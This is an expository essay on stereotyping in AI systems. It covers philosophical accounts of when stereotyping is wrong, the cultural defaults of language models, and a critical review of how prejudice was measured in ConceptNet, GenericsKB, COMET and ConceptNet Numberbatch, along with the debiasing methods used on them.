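That comparison is rather unfair to the models. When only a person's group is known, the best predictions are near the middle of the group, so even an ideal predictor would score well above 50%. The result mainly shows how little information a profile contains about the individual.

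Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profile with a simulated conversation about careers or investments, and the 81% fell to 32%. But the correlation fell too, to 0.54 for careers and 0.57 for investments, both lower than with no information about the user. GPT-5.1 moved away from the group's average without getting closer to the person. Another model had written the user's side of these conversations from the same demographic profiles, so they contained little new information about anyone's values, whereas asking a guest about dinner would reveal something new about that guest.

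### What might be wrong with stereotyping someone

Those who defend judging people by their group usually argue that group statistics are evidence like any other. Schauer's example is a rule that makes pilots retire at 60. Some older pilots fly as well as younger ones, but flying skill declines with age, and Schauer argues that policy would be impossible without such generalisations.

Blum accepts that such rules can be reasonable but thinks Schauer doesn't distinguish them clearly enough from stereotypes. Blum uses "stereotype" more narrowly than the neutral sense of the word, to mean a false or misleading generalisation that people hold on to despite evidence against it. In Blum's example, Jim thinks Finnish-Americans are dishonest, and when he meets an honest one, he either doubts what he sees or treats the person as an exception. According to Blum, people who stereotype in this way distance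 themselves from members of the group and fail to see them as individuals or notice how much they differ from one another.

Valid statistics can also lead to bad treatment. Blum notes that Latino students had the highest dropout rate of any major ethnic group in the United States. A teacher should not treat a particular Latino student as a likely dropout, but might reasonably watch for early signs of trouble and offer help sooner. The teacher would then be using the statistic to decide where to look for evidence about the student, and a program could likewise use a cultural generalisation to decide what to ask.

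The philosopher Erin Beeghly defines stereotyping more broadly, as judging a person by group membership. By this definition, stereotyping is common and not always wrong. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly argues that the failure named in the title has only a limited role in explaining when stereotyping is wrong. According to Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, Beeghly's 2025 book, *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?*, holds that stereotyping can be wrong because it involves prejudice, harms or disrespects people, or undermines their equality or freedom, and that no single one of these explains every case.

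Puddifoot admires the book but doubts that the theory can settle disagreements. Two people may agree that a remark is disrespectful and still disagree about whether its benefits outweigh the disrespect. Beeghly relies partly on the testimony of people who have experienced stereotyping, but the definition is so broad that everyone has experienced it. This is a problem for anyone who wants a rule that software could apply. The list is still useful to developers because it includes harms that an accuracy score would miss.

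A belief might also wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. Basu (2018), in *The wrongs of racist beliefs*, considers a person who believes, because of your race, that you are a bad tipper. Basu argues that this belief can wrong you even when the evidence seems to support it, as it may in an unjust society. Most accounts would instead locate the wrong in a false belief or bad reasoning. *Doxastic wrongs, non-spurious generalizations and particularized beliefs* argues that a belief need not be false or negative to wrong someone, so even a true and flattering belief could do so.

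*There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* rejects the idea, trying to separate a belief from everything connected with it and denying that the belief alone wrongs anyone. According to McKenna's review of *Prejudice*, the philosopher Endre Begby argues that prejudiced beliefs are usually false, but that the people who hold them may be justified by the evidence they have. A developer who trusts a popular database could be in that position.

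The dispute matters less for software than for people. Whether or not a program can have beliefs, its suggestions, warnings and rankings affect people, and both sides can agree that these may be wrong.

Basu's later work is easier to apply. In *Radical moral encroachment*, Basu (2019) argues that the amount of evidence a belief needs depends on the moral stakes. This resembles the calculation in which a worse mistake required a higher probability, but Basu also counts the risk of wronging people through what we believe about them. Either approach would require little evidence for a guess about dinner and a great deal for a guess about honesty.

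### The cost of ignoring culture

If developers avoid all these problems by having their programs ignore culture, everyone gets whatever the program does by default. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measured how far language models' answers to survey questions were from those of six countries. With no cultural instructions, GPT-5 was at a distance of 87 from the United States and 187 from India, the next nearest country. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 was at 52 from the United States and 258 from China.

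The researchers then told the models which culture to represent. A smaller distance means a closer match to that country.

| Country | GPT-5, no instruction | GPT-5, told the country | DeepSeek, no instruction | DeepSeek, told the country |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Japan | 255 | 253 | 252 | 98 |
| China | 237 | 181 | 258 | 180 |
| India | 187 | 128 | 168 | 81 |
| France | 205 | 159 | 153 | 209 |
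| Iran | 202 | 203 | 154 | 126 |

The instruction helped in seven of the ten cases, made almost no difference in two, and made DeepSeek's match with France worse. Even when instructed to represent France, GPT-5 gave answers closer to those of the United States (75) than to those of France (159).

So ignoring culture does disadvantage people, mainly those whose customs differ from the default. That default is not always American. When Miao and colleagues gave no clues about the user, most models declined to name a country and the rest most often chose the United States, but their answers were mostly in metric units.

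The problems caused by leaving out cultural information are a good reason to provide it, but a much weaker reason to guess who needs it. A recipe can give temperatures in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and an assistant can mention that dinner hours vary and ask what time suits the guest. These options take a little of the user's time, so developers prefer to guess, and a guess is often fine for something as harmless as units.

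### Dinner, advice and honesty

If an assistant suggests that a Mexican guest might like a light meal, the host can easily correct a wrong guess by asking the guest, who at worst will probably go home hungry. But the host can do this only if they can see that the assistant guessed, and Pawar and colleagues want models to tell users when they make such assumptions. They also worry that constant wrong guesses could become a lasting slight to people from immigrant or mixed backgrounds, though they did not measure this.

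Personal advice is riskier because the user may not notice the assumption. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that stating a user's country moved the advice of all three models it tested towards more collectivist values, with large effects. An Indian and an American who both ask whether to take a job far from their parents might get different answers. The Indian user may want more collectivist advice, or may be asking a chatbot because their relatives have already given the traditional answer.

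Using someone's culture to judge them dishonest or dangerous is worse than using it to guess when they eat dinner. The person may never see the judgement and cannot easily disprove it, and if it is wrong, they could lose a job or be visited by the police. The evidence about national character is also weaker than the evidence about dinner hours.

The same custom can be the basis for a harmless suggestion or a harmful judgement. GlobalMind's imaginary Korean businessman would benefit from advice to leave a tip. That advice is about the restaurant, and the program needs only his location to give it. If the program instead showed the waiter a message that Korean customers don't tip, it would be predicting the businessman's behaviour from his nationality. The waiter might then neglect the businessman, who might leave a small tip because of the poor service and so seem to confirm the prediction.

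## Measuring prejudice and unequal coverage in the knowledge bases

For about twenty years after Open Mind Common Sense opened, nobody seems to have counted how many of the stored statements about particular groups were flattering or insulting. The 2002 quality check had used too small a sample to cover individual groups. Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, made the first such count, for ConceptNet and for GenericsKB, a collection of generic sentences mostly from web pages. They were looking for representational harm, meaning harm done by how a group is portrayed or left out rather than by the loss of a job, loan or service.

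### From assertions to labels

The researchers searched for 329 target words in four categories, with about 160 for national or ethnic origin, 120 for professions, 40 for gender and a dozen for religion. Many came from an existing test of stereotypes in language models, and the researchers added others to fill gaps. They acknowledge that the list omits some groups, including non-binary people.

Some of the targets are not groups of people. The origin list has "India" as well as "Indian", and the religion list has "church", "Bible" and "Sharia". Other targets are ambiguous. ConceptNet writes its terms in lower case, so a search for "turkey" or "china" would also find statements about poultry and porcelain. "Drawer" is listed as a profession, but in a common-sense knowledge base it usually means part of a desk.

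GenericsKB already consists of sentences. For ConceptNet, the researchers turned each assertion into a sentence by replacing the relation with an English phrase, so that (lawyer, HasProperty, dishonest) would become something like "lawyer is dishonest". They then masked the target word. In "Chinese people are very reclusive group of people", one of the statements they print, "Chinese" would become "XYZ". Masking was necessary because classifiers can be biased. A classifier that has learned to associate the word "Muslim" with violence might label any sentence about Muslims negative.

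Two programs then labelled each masked sentence positive, negative or neutral. The first, VADER, measures sentiment, or emotional tone, by combining ratings from a word list into a score between −1 and 1. The study counted a score of 0.05 or more as positive and −0.05 or less as negative. VADER's developers recommend these cut-offs, but they are so close to zero that one mildly emotional word is usually enough to cross them.

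The second program measures regard, or how favourably a sentence presents the people it is about. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, introduced the measure because a sentence's tone can differ from the respect it shows for a person. For example, "XYZ was delighted to get away with the fraud" contains a cheerful word but makes XYZ look bad. They built their classifier to judge text that language models had written about people, which is rather different from ConceptNet's short phrases.

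### The two formulas

Mehrabi and colleagues call a positive label favouritism and a negative one prejudice. Their measure of overgeneralisation is the share of statements about a group that have one of these labels. For negative statements about a group *g*, it is

*O*⁻(*g*) = (negative statements about *g* / all statements about *g*) × 100,

and the formula for positive statements is the same. Despite its name, the measure does not test whether a statement generalises too far. A true statement with a negative label counts, while a false one with a neutral label does not.

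Disparity measures how much the groups differ. The researchers take the variance across groups, which is the average squared distance from the mean, first for the number of statements about each group and then for the percentages. Here is an invented example with three groups:

| Group | Statements | Negative | *O*⁻ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| B | 100 | 11 | 11% |
| C | 10 | 2 | 20% |

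The mean of the three percentages is 11, so the disparity in negative statements is

((2 − 11)² + (11 − 11)² + (20 − 11)²) / 3 = 54.

The same calculation for the number of statements gives about 6,022.

Group C has a large effect on the first of these results, although it has only ten statements. If the classifier had labelled one of C's two negative statements neutral, C's percentage would have been 10 and the disparity would have been about 16 instead of 54. The formula gives every group equal weight, regardless of how many statements it has.

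### What the study found

| | ConceptNet | GenericsKB |
|---|---:|---:|
| Positive or negative by sentiment | 4.5% | 36.5% |
| Positive or negative by regard | 3.4% | 38.6% |
| Variance in number of statements | 141,538 | 238,277 |
| Variance in % positive, sentiment | 20.4 | 172 |
| Variance in % negative, sentiment | 4.03 | 79 |
| Variance in % positive, regard | 3.74 | 131 |
| Variance in % negative, regard | 8.74 | 238 |

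Variances are easier to interpret as their square roots, standard deviations. In ConceptNet, the number of statements about each group had a standard deviation of about 376, and the percentage of those statements rated negative by the regard measure had a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. In GenericsKB, the standard deviation of that percentage was about 15 points.

Some groups had no statements and others had thousands, up to about 6,000 for one group in GenericsKB. Positive or negative statements made up as much as about 16% of a single group's statements in ConceptNet and 60% in GenericsKB. "Muslim" had a high share of negative statements by sentiment. "British" had high shares of both positive and negative statements, "teacher" had a high positive share, and "sharia" came out negative in both knowledge bases.

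Mehrabi and colleagues quote ConceptNet assertions such as (politician, CapableOf, tell lies), (greece, AtLocation, corrupt politicians) and (church, AtLocation, child molesters). In another, grandmothers forward "numerous annoying prayer emails", which looks like one volunteer's complaint about a particular grandmother.

An appendix gives the average share of neutral statements in ConceptNet by category. Measured by sentiment, the non-neutral share was 9.2% for professions, 4.5% for gender, 4.4% for religion and 2.3% for origin. Origin was also lowest when measured by regard, at 2.2%. The appendix figures vary too much between groups to be consistent with the main results, so they must have been calculated differently and are only a rough guide. Still, they suggest that statements about nations and peoples, the main concern for anyone using ConceptNet to compare cultures, are rarely positive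 or negative in tone. Even neutral statements about a people's food, dress or habits could still be stereotypes.

Some of the disparity is due to chance. Suppose that ConceptNet had 50 statements about every group, and that each statement had the same 2% chance of being negative. The expected variance of the groups' percentages would be 0.02 × 0.98 / 50 × 10,000, or about 3.9. The study's figure for negative sentiment was 4.03. A variance of about 4 can therefore arise by chance alone, although this does not show that ConceptNet treats the groups equally, because the real groups differ enormously in their number of statements. The variances in GenericsKB are too large to dismiss so easily, though some of the increase is to be expected, because percentages near 40 can vary more than percentages near 4.

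Disparity in the number of statements is also hard to interpret, because English speakers use "he" much more often than "stepfather" and mention Americans more often than Cape Verdeans. A program with no information about Cape Verdeans serves them badly, but it would be strange to aim for an equal number of statements about every group, and the study does not propose a fair number.

### Why GenericsKB scored so much higher

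The two knowledge bases differ by a factor of about ten, probably in large part because they contain different kinds of sentences. ConceptNet's statements are short, and many come from dictionaries. GenericsKB has complete sentences, which are longer and so more likely to include an emotional word.

Bhakthavatsalam, Anastasiades and Clark (2020) built GenericsKB by selecting 3.4 million sentences from about 1.7 billion. Around nine tenths of the selected sentences came from a 2001 crawl of .edu websites, most of which belong to American universities. The rest came from Simple English Wikipedia and a collection of science texts.

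The sentences had to pass 27 rules, which favoured sentences that start with a plural noun, such as "Dogs are...", and rejected any with a personal pronoun, a modal verb such as "should", a negation or a digit. These rules are sensible for finding generic statements but unfortunate for statements about people. "Lawyers are dishonest" would pass, while "Lawyers are not dishonest" would fail for its negation and "About 10% of lawyers are dishonest" for its digits. The software did treat some quantifiers better than early versions of ConceptNet had, recording "most" or "some" in a separate field when a sentence began with either word.

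Crowdworkers checked 10,000 of the sentences that passed the rules to see whether each expressed a "useful, general truth", with instructions to reject subjective remarks. Two workers judged each sentence. They agreed 70.1% of the time, and about two thirds of their shared judgements were "no". A classifier trained on these judgements gave every sentence a score. The full GenericsKB keeps the low-scoring sentences, while a smaller edition, GenericsKB-Best, has 774,621 of the higher-scoring ones and 246,247 short statements built from ConceptNet and two other resources. Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues found that 85% of a sample of 100 sentences from GenericsKB-Best were useful general truths.

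A count of positive and negative statements could therefore differ a good deal between the two editions. The crowdworkers would have rejected some of the full edition's slanted sentences as opinion. Because the better edition borrows from ConceptNet, finding the same prejudice in both would not independently confirm it.

The headline of the university's news article on the study, *‘That’s Just Common Sense’* (Gruet, 2022), refers to bias in "up to 38.6%" of the facts used by AI. That figure is for GenericsKB alone and includes favourable statements. It is also based on the classifier's labels, so its accuracy depends on how often the classifier was right.

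### How often the classifiers were right

Mehrabi and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label 1,000 statements from ConceptNet and more than 500 from GenericsKB as favouritism, prejudice or neutral. Three workers labelled each statement.

The workers often disagreed with each other. Their agreement on ConceptNet had a kappa of 0.38, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually call a kappa of this size fair or, more leniently, moderate. If two workers would agree half the time by chance, it means they agreed 69% of the time. Some of the classifiers' apparent mistakes may therefore be cases on which people disagree too.

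Even so, the classifiers did poorly at detecting prejudice in ConceptNet. The regard classifier had a precision of 0.34, so the workers disagreed with about two in three of its prejudice labels. The sentiment classifier's main problem was that it missed about three in four of the statements the workers considered prejudiced.

The sentiment classifier may do even worse on ConceptNet as a whole. The researchers chose statements at random but made sure each type was well represented. They probably sorted the statements into types by the classifiers' labels, in which case flagged statements made up a much larger share of the sample than of ConceptNet. Prejudiced statements that the classifier had labelled neutral would then be underrepresented, and the classifier would appear to miss a smaller share of prejudiced statements than it does.

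False alarms and misses affect a total in opposite directions. If precision is the share of flagged statements that are really prejudiced, and recall is the share of prejudiced statements that the classifier flags, then

true share = flagged share × precision / recall.

Suppose a classifier with a precision of 0.34 and a recall of 0.25 flags 3% of statements as prejudiced. The true share would be 3 × 0.34 / 0.25, or about 4.1%. The classifier's total would be roughly right, even though most of the statements it flagged were harmless and it missed most of the prejudiced ones. So the study's low overall figures for ConceptNet could be about right. But a maintainer could not use such a classifier to decide which statements to delete, or to rank groups unless it made the same kinds of mistake about all of them.

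### What tone can and cannot detect

Many stereotypes have no emotional tone. "Mexicans think that dinner is coffee and cookies", the line from the e-mail assistant, contains no insult or emotional word. A measure of tone would probably not flag it, or statements that women do the laundry or that the guests at a Mexican party dance salsa. Programs for comparing cultures retrieve these kinds of statements. *Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of research on how machines interpret images, gives two more examples of stereotypes in ConceptNet: (doctor, IsA, male) and (nurse, IsA, female). The words "male" and "female" are neutral, and the prejudice lies in pairing each with a particular profession.

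Masking the group's name makes such stereotypes harder to detect, because whether a sentence is a stereotype often depends on the group. "XYZ are good at maths" is close to a job requirement if XYZ are accountants, but a familiar stereotype if they are Asians. With the name removed, the classifier has to give both sentences the same label.

The same problem can produce false alarms. "XYZ fight in wars" sounds bad, but it describes a soldier's job. Similarly, dentists deal with toothache, and prosecutors deal with crime. The list of professions also includes "prisoner". This may be why professions had the highest share of positive and negative statements by sentiment, even if volunteers weren't prejudiced against them.

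True statements about suffering also have a negative tone. The phrases that the classifiers flagged for "female" included the prejudiced "bitch" and "weaker sex", but also "cervical cancer". The link between women and cervical cancer is medical information, and removing it would not improve anyone's view of women. Similarly, a sentence about a people's experience of war or famine may be both negative and important to them.

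### "British" and "Muslim"

The result for "british" is probably mostly an accident of how dictionaries label words. The study's appendix shows phrases from the statements flagged as negative for this target. They include the legal terms "antisocial behaviour order" and "actual bodily harm", as well as "accident and emergency" (what British hospitals call the emergency room) and "bedevilled" (the British spelling of "bedeviled").

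According to ConceptNet's documentation, the HasContext relation links a word to the subject, technical field or regional dialect in which people use it. For example, "arvo", Australian slang for afternoon, has the context Australia. ConceptNet's *en british* page lists "flick knife", "bell end" (a vulgar insult) and "sickle cell anaemia" with the context "british". All three entries are about British English, but once the software has turned them into sentences and masked "british", they look like statements that associate a group with knives, insults and disease.

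The same page lists "pansies" among the things that "british" is a type of, which is an actual insult. A count that combines this with the spelling of "anaemia" is a poor measure of how ConceptNet portrays the British. It could also make them look worse off than nationalities whose varieties of English have fewer entries of their own in Wiktionary.

For "muslim", the evidence is more mixed. ConceptNet's *en muslim (n)* page draws only on dictionaries and lists two types of Muslim, "jihadist" and "sunni". Each may be defensible as a dictionary entry, but a program that looks up types of Muslim will get militants as half of the answer and no Shia. The *en islamophobic* page links that word to "muslim", "fear" and "hatred", which correctly describes hostility towards Muslims. If the classifiers treated such links as statements about Muslims, they counted a description of prejudice as prejudice.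 The links could still cause problems, because a program that ignores relation types can get from "muslim" to "hatred" in two steps.

Mehrabi and colleagues published their data, the classifiers' labels and the workers' judgements in a public repository, *Commonsense bias*, so anyone can remove the dialect labels and recalculate the figure for "british", or check how many statements each percentage is based on.

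### Later measurements

The figures describe ConceptNet 5.7, and the maintainers have changed the data since. They had already removed some harmful assertions in 2017, which ConceptNet's release notes attribute to "disruptive or confused" Open Mind contributors. Version 5.8 added the filter for offensive entries, but the maintainer admits in its announcement to not having looked at everything and to being able to check properly only in English. The "pansies" entry is still in version 5.8. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2021 count on this version, so the filter's effect on the percentages is unknown.

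In the best-known follow-up, *Where Does Bias in Common Sense Knowledge Models Come From?*, Melotte, Ilievski and colleagues (2022) studied COMET, a language model trained on a knowledge base so that it can write new assertions. They combined three language models of different sizes with two knowledge bases and compared the output. Larger models tended to be more nuanced in their biases, but they were more biased than smaller ones in some categories, such as what religions are useful for. Melotte and colleagues attribute this to larger models learning more from ordinary text before they are trained on a knowledge base.

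A biased assertion from COMET may have come from its underlying language model and not from ConceptNet, so COMET's output cannot be used to count the biased assertions in ConceptNet. Gruet's article blurs this distinction. It reports that the study by Mehrabi and colleagues found Muslims associated with terrorism and Mexicans with poverty, but the study's matching examples, (muslim, Causes, terrorism) and (mexican, Causes, poverty), were generated by COMET.

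Melotte and colleagues used sentiment and regard again, so their results share the weaknesses of those measures. But they also looked for unusual keywords and compared different kinds of relation. Separating the relations could prevent the error about British English by distinguishing statements about where people use a word from statements about what a group is like.

There is still little research on the subject. In *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, Kraft and Usbeck (2022) reviewed work on social bias in knowledge graphs, a broader class of database that includes ConceptNet, and focused on encyclopaedic ones. They found 18 publications, according to Kraft's doctoral dissertation. The 2026 survey of computer vision repeats the claim that ConceptNet contains gender stereotypes but does not count them. It also notes that knowledge bases have an advantage over language models because their biases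 are explicit and people can inspect them. For example, anyone can open the page for "british" and see which entries are insults and which are only words that British people use.

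## How the stereotypes reach other systems, and the evidence of harm

Stereotypes in ConceptNet can spread far beyond the people who read its pages when developers train other software on it, and users of that software may never learn where the stereotypes came from. Some developers trained language models on ConceptNet's assertions to generate new ones. Others used the assertions to adjust word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in related ways.

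### A model that writes new assertions

COMET's developers took GPT, an early OpenAI language model trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on ConceptNet so that, given a concept and a relation, it could supply the missing concept. Other researchers used COMET to supply background knowledge to their own programs, which could therefore pick up answers such as that "mexican" causes "poverty" and "muslim" causes "terrorism".

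Mehrabi and colleagues gave COMET each of their 329 target words with each of its 34 relations and kept the ten highest-ranked answers for each pair, which produced about 112,000 statements. They labelled these with the same sentiment and regard classifiers they used on ConceptNet.

| Statements labelled positive or negative | ConceptNet | COMET |
|---|---:|---:|
| By sentiment | 4.5% | 37.4% |
| By regard | 3.4% | 21.8% |

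The regard classifier rated about a quarter of COMET's statements about religious targets as negative. The classifiers make many mistakes, but crowdworkers also rated 44% of a sample of COMET's statements as positive or negative.

The way the researchers prompted COMET probably explains much of the gap. ConceptNet has no assertion about what a policeman causes unless someone has entered one, and many of its assertions are dictionary links. COMET had to generate ten answers for every combination, and its answers for what a policeman causes included "death". Few sensible answers to such a question exist, so the figures are a poor guide to how often COMET would produce such statements in normal use. But it could have generated something harmless, and the link it produced between Mexicans and poverty must reflect something in its training.

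### ConceptNet or the original language model?

Asking the same questions of a version of GPT without the ConceptNet training could show whether "poverty" came from ConceptNet or from GPT, but Mehrabi and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

Da, Le Bras and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models*, trained language models on only a few assertions and found that the models quickly learned to produce new ones. They concluded that this training mainly teaches a model how to express knowledge it already has. If that is true of COMET, it learned from ConceptNet how to complete assertions, but "poverty" may have come from the text GPT was first trained on. Melotte and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the greater bias of some larger models.

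Mehrabi and colleagues tried to fix the problem by removing from ConceptNet every statement that either classifier had labelled positive or negative, and retraining COMET on the rest. Crowdworkers then judged 3,000 statements from the old and new versions.

| | Original COMET | Retrained COMET |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neutral by sentiment | 62.6% | 63.2% |
| Neutral by regard | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Neutral according to crowdworkers | 55.8% | 60.5% |
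| Quality according to crowdworkers | 55.8 | 49.9 |

The classifiers' figures hardly changed, even though the same classifiers had chosen which statements to remove from ConceptNet. If those statements had been the main source of the flagged output, removing them all should have made a large difference. Most of that output therefore probably came from GPT's earlier training or from how the researchers questioned the model. The crowdworkers' figures improved by nearly five percentage points, however, so ConceptNet probably contributed some of it.

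Quality, meaning the validity of the statements, fell slightly more than neutrality rose. This may be because the filter was crude. It removed praise as well as insults, and if the researchers applied it to all the training data, COMET would also have lost statements like "a toothache causes pain".

The filter in ConceptNet 5.8 was more selective because it used Wiktionary's "offensive" and "slur" labels and a hand-made list of links to block. ConceptNet's reported scores on tests of word meaning did not change significantly. Those tests differ from the crowdworkers' ratings, but the result suggests that developers can remove slurs without losing much useful knowledge. Subtler stereotypes are harder to remove because no dictionary labels them.

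### The story test

Mehrabi and colleagues also tested a program that continues a prompt with a story of three to five sentences. Its developers had further trained the language model GPT-2 on ConceptNet and ATOMIC. The researchers wrote 30 templates, such as "People are discussing about XYZ", and filled them with their target words. From about 3,000 prompts, the program generated 12,000 sentences.

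For some religious targets, up to 60% of the results were negative, while for others none were. Some templates invited opinions, for example by mentioning people who "are talking about what they think of XYZ", and stories often depend on something going wrong. That could raise the negative share for every group, but it would not explain the differences between groups.

Chance could explain part of the difference. The program wrote an average of only about nine stories per target. Sentences in the same story tend to share a tone, so 36 sentences from nine stories are less informative than 36 from separate stories. Even if every group had nine stories and the same 30% chance of each being negative, the percentage of negative stories would vary between groups with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.

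The prejudice in the stories could also have come from GPT-2's original training text, ConceptNet or ATOMIC. The test shows that a system trained partly on ConceptNet produced negative stories about some groups, but without results from GPT-2 alone, it does not show how much ConceptNet contributed.

### A sentiment classifier that preferred some names

ConceptNet's developers publish word embeddings called ConceptNet Numberbatch. They start with embeddings that other groups have trained on news and web pages, then use ConceptNet's links to bring related words closer together. An offensive link can therefore affect a word's position even in programs that use Numberbatch without using ConceptNet directly. When releasing version 5.8, the maintainers acknowledged that Numberbatch would learn the "hateful synonyms" that some ordinary words had acquired from dictionary entries.

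But embeddings can be prejudiced even without data from ConceptNet. Robyn Speer, who maintained ConceptNet, demonstrated this in July 2017 in the ConceptNet tutorial *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, which built a sentiment classifier from ordinary components. Speer used GloVe, a popular set of embeddings that Stanford researchers had trained on web pages, and a published list of positive and negative words. A simple program learned to classify words as positive or negative based on their embeddings, and was right about 95% of the words held back for testing. It scored a sentence by averaging the scores of its words, with positive numbers for good sentiment and negative numbers for bad.

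| Sentence | Score |
|---|---:|
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

Each score for a name is an average over four words, so the scores for "Emily" and "Shaniqua" themselves must differ by more than 10 points, about the gap between "world-famous" (6.9) and "fragile" (−4.0). Nobody had given the program any information about names or cuisines. It had learned only that certain words are positive or negative, and it scored other words similarly to their neighbours.

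Speer then compared 153 names from four lists: names typical of white, Black and Hispanic Americans, and Arab or Muslim names. The F-value in the table below is the ratio of the variation between these groups to the variation within them, so a lower F-value means ethnicity made less difference to a name's score.

| Embeddings | Sources | Accuracy on sentiment words | F-value |
|---|---|---:|---:|
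| GloVe | Web pages | 95.0% | 13.0 |
| word2vec | Google News | 94.3% | 15.6 |
| Numberbatch | Other embeddings and ConceptNet, with a step to reduce bias | 97.5% | 3.8 |

With GloVe, the group a name belonged to explained about 21% of the variation in scores. Judging by the F-value, it explained roughly 7% with Numberbatch, which is much better but still more than chance would usually produce.

The worst results in this demonstration came from embeddings trained on web and news text, and ConceptNet was part of the remedy. So although the demonstration comes from ConceptNet's maintainer, it isn't evidence that ConceptNet's volunteers made anyone's classifier racist.

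Some readers objected that nobody builds serious systems this way. Speer replied a month later in ConceptNet's *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google*, using Perspective, a service from an offshoot of Google that rates how "toxic" a comment is. Perspective gave "Hello, my name is Emily" a 4% chance of being toxic, but 21% when the name was "Shaniqua". A sentence calling Christianity a major world religion scored 37%, compared with 66% for Islam.

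In April 2018, Speer corrected part of the post. Speer had assumed that Perspective used word2vec, but it did not. Its team attributed the higher scores for names such as "DeShawn" to the way the system handled words outside its vocabulary. That might explain the scores for names, but it hardly explains the difference between Christianity and Islam. The scores are evidence that a public service produced stereotyped output, but the post does not connect them to ConceptNet.

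### How Numberbatch's developers reduced its bias

Speer had first encountered the problem while analysing restaurant reviews. A program based on embeddings ranked Mexican restaurants lower, although neither the star ratings nor the text of the reviews justified it. The word "Mexican" often appears near "illegal" in web discussions of immigration, so the program treated "Mexican" as a negative word.

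The April 2017 release of Numberbatch was the first with a step to remove such associations. For gender, ConceptNet describes the process as follows:

1. Sort words by whether a gender distinction is appropriate. It is for "mother" and "father", but not for "homemaker" and "programmer". The developers based this on judgements that other researchers had collected from the public.
2. Adjust the numbers for words in the inappropriate group so that the distinction comes out at zero.
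3. Test the result on different words from those used to find the bias.

In its simplest form, the adjustment is a subtraction. Suppose *g* is a vector of length 1 that points from female words towards male ones. A word's vector *v* then becomes

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *g*)*g*,

which removes the part of *v* that points along *g* and leaves the rest alone.

The developers had no similar public judgements for ethnicity and religion, so they weakened the association between words for ethnic and religious groups and words with positive or negative sentiment. This would help separate "Mexican" from "illegal" but do little about stereotypes without an emotional tone.

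In ConceptNet's own tests, the process removed nearly all the measured gender bias and reduced the ethnic and religious bias. It also lowered accuracy on word-similarity tests by about 1%. Speer later claimed that there was no trade-off, because the sentiment classifier was more accurate with Numberbatch than with GloVe or word2vec. But Numberbatch also draws on different sources from those embeddings, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reducing bias. The small drop in the word-similarity tests is a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost.

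In July 2017 the developers also removed harmful volunteer entries from ConceptNet itself, in version 5.5.5. According to the release notes, earlier filters had caught some of these entries, but the filters stopped working after a change in how ConceptNet represents terms, and the entries came back. The maintainers called 5.5.5 a minor release, meaning that its corrections affected relatively few links. The version that Mehrabi and colleagues examined came out almost two years later and still contained insults about women, lawyers and churches.

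### Did the debiasing work?

In 2019, Sweeney and Najafian, in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, compared Numberbatch with GloVe and word2vec. They trained a sentiment classifier on each set, much as Speer had, and used it to estimate the probability that each word for a nationality or religion was negative. They then scaled these probabilities to add up to 1 and measured how far they were from being equal. For *t* groups with shares *p*₁ to *p*ₜ, the measure is

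Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*t* *p*ᵢ),

which is zero when all the shares are equal. If three religions had shares of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, for example, the result would be about 0.15.

| | GloVe | word2vec | Numberbatch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| National origin | 0.6225 | 0.1945 | 0.0102 |
| Religion | 0.3692 | 0.1026 | 0.0291 |

Numberbatch did best on both nationality and religion, though its lead over word2vec was much smaller for religion. Sweeney and Najafian credit its mixture of sources, while Speer emphasised the debiasing step. Sweeney and Najafian's comparison can't show which mattered more, because it did not include a version of Numberbatch without debiasing.

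Numberbatch also had an advantage in this test because its developers had deliberately weakened the association between groups and sentiment words, the same association the test measures. A good result shows that the adjustment worked as intended, but not that it removed other stereotypes. The measure also compares groups only with one another, so embeddings that placed every nationality equally close to insults would get a perfect score.

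Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argue that debiasing mostly hides gender associations. Suppose a word's vector has two numbers, one for gender (negative is female) and one for something else. "Nurse" is (−0.6, 0.8), "receptionist" is (−0.5, 0.7) and "engineer" is (0.6, −0.4). Setting the gender number to zero gives (0, 0.8), (0, 0.7) and (0, −0.4). "Nurse" is no longer on the female side but is still close to "receptionist" and far from "engineer", so a program could still group the words by their old gender associations.

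They tested this on two sets of embeddings that other researchers had debiased for gender. They took the 500 words with the strongest male associations before debiasing and the 500 with the strongest female ones, and had a program divide them into two clusters without gender labels. In the set debiased by subtraction, the clusters matched the old associations for 92.5% of the words, down from 99.9% before debiasing. In the other set, the figure was 85.6%, down from 100%.

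Gonen and Goldberg tested only gender bias, and they did not test Numberbatch. But Numberbatch's developers adapted their gender debiasing from the method that produced the 92.5% result, so their method probably has the same weakness. Schlender and Spanakis (2020), in *'Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness'*, found religious bias remaining in Numberbatch's August 2019 release, which its developers had already debiased. A different technique, which dampens the biased directions instead of setting them to zero, reduced the measured religious bias by a further 55% on average.

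When announcing that release on ConceptNet's blog, Speer agreed that debiasing was not enough but thought it still worth doing. Speer also warned that one fairer component does not make a whole system fair, and urged developers to test their own systems' output. This is sensible advice, since an embedding is several steps away from anything a user sees.

### Stereotypes in current language models

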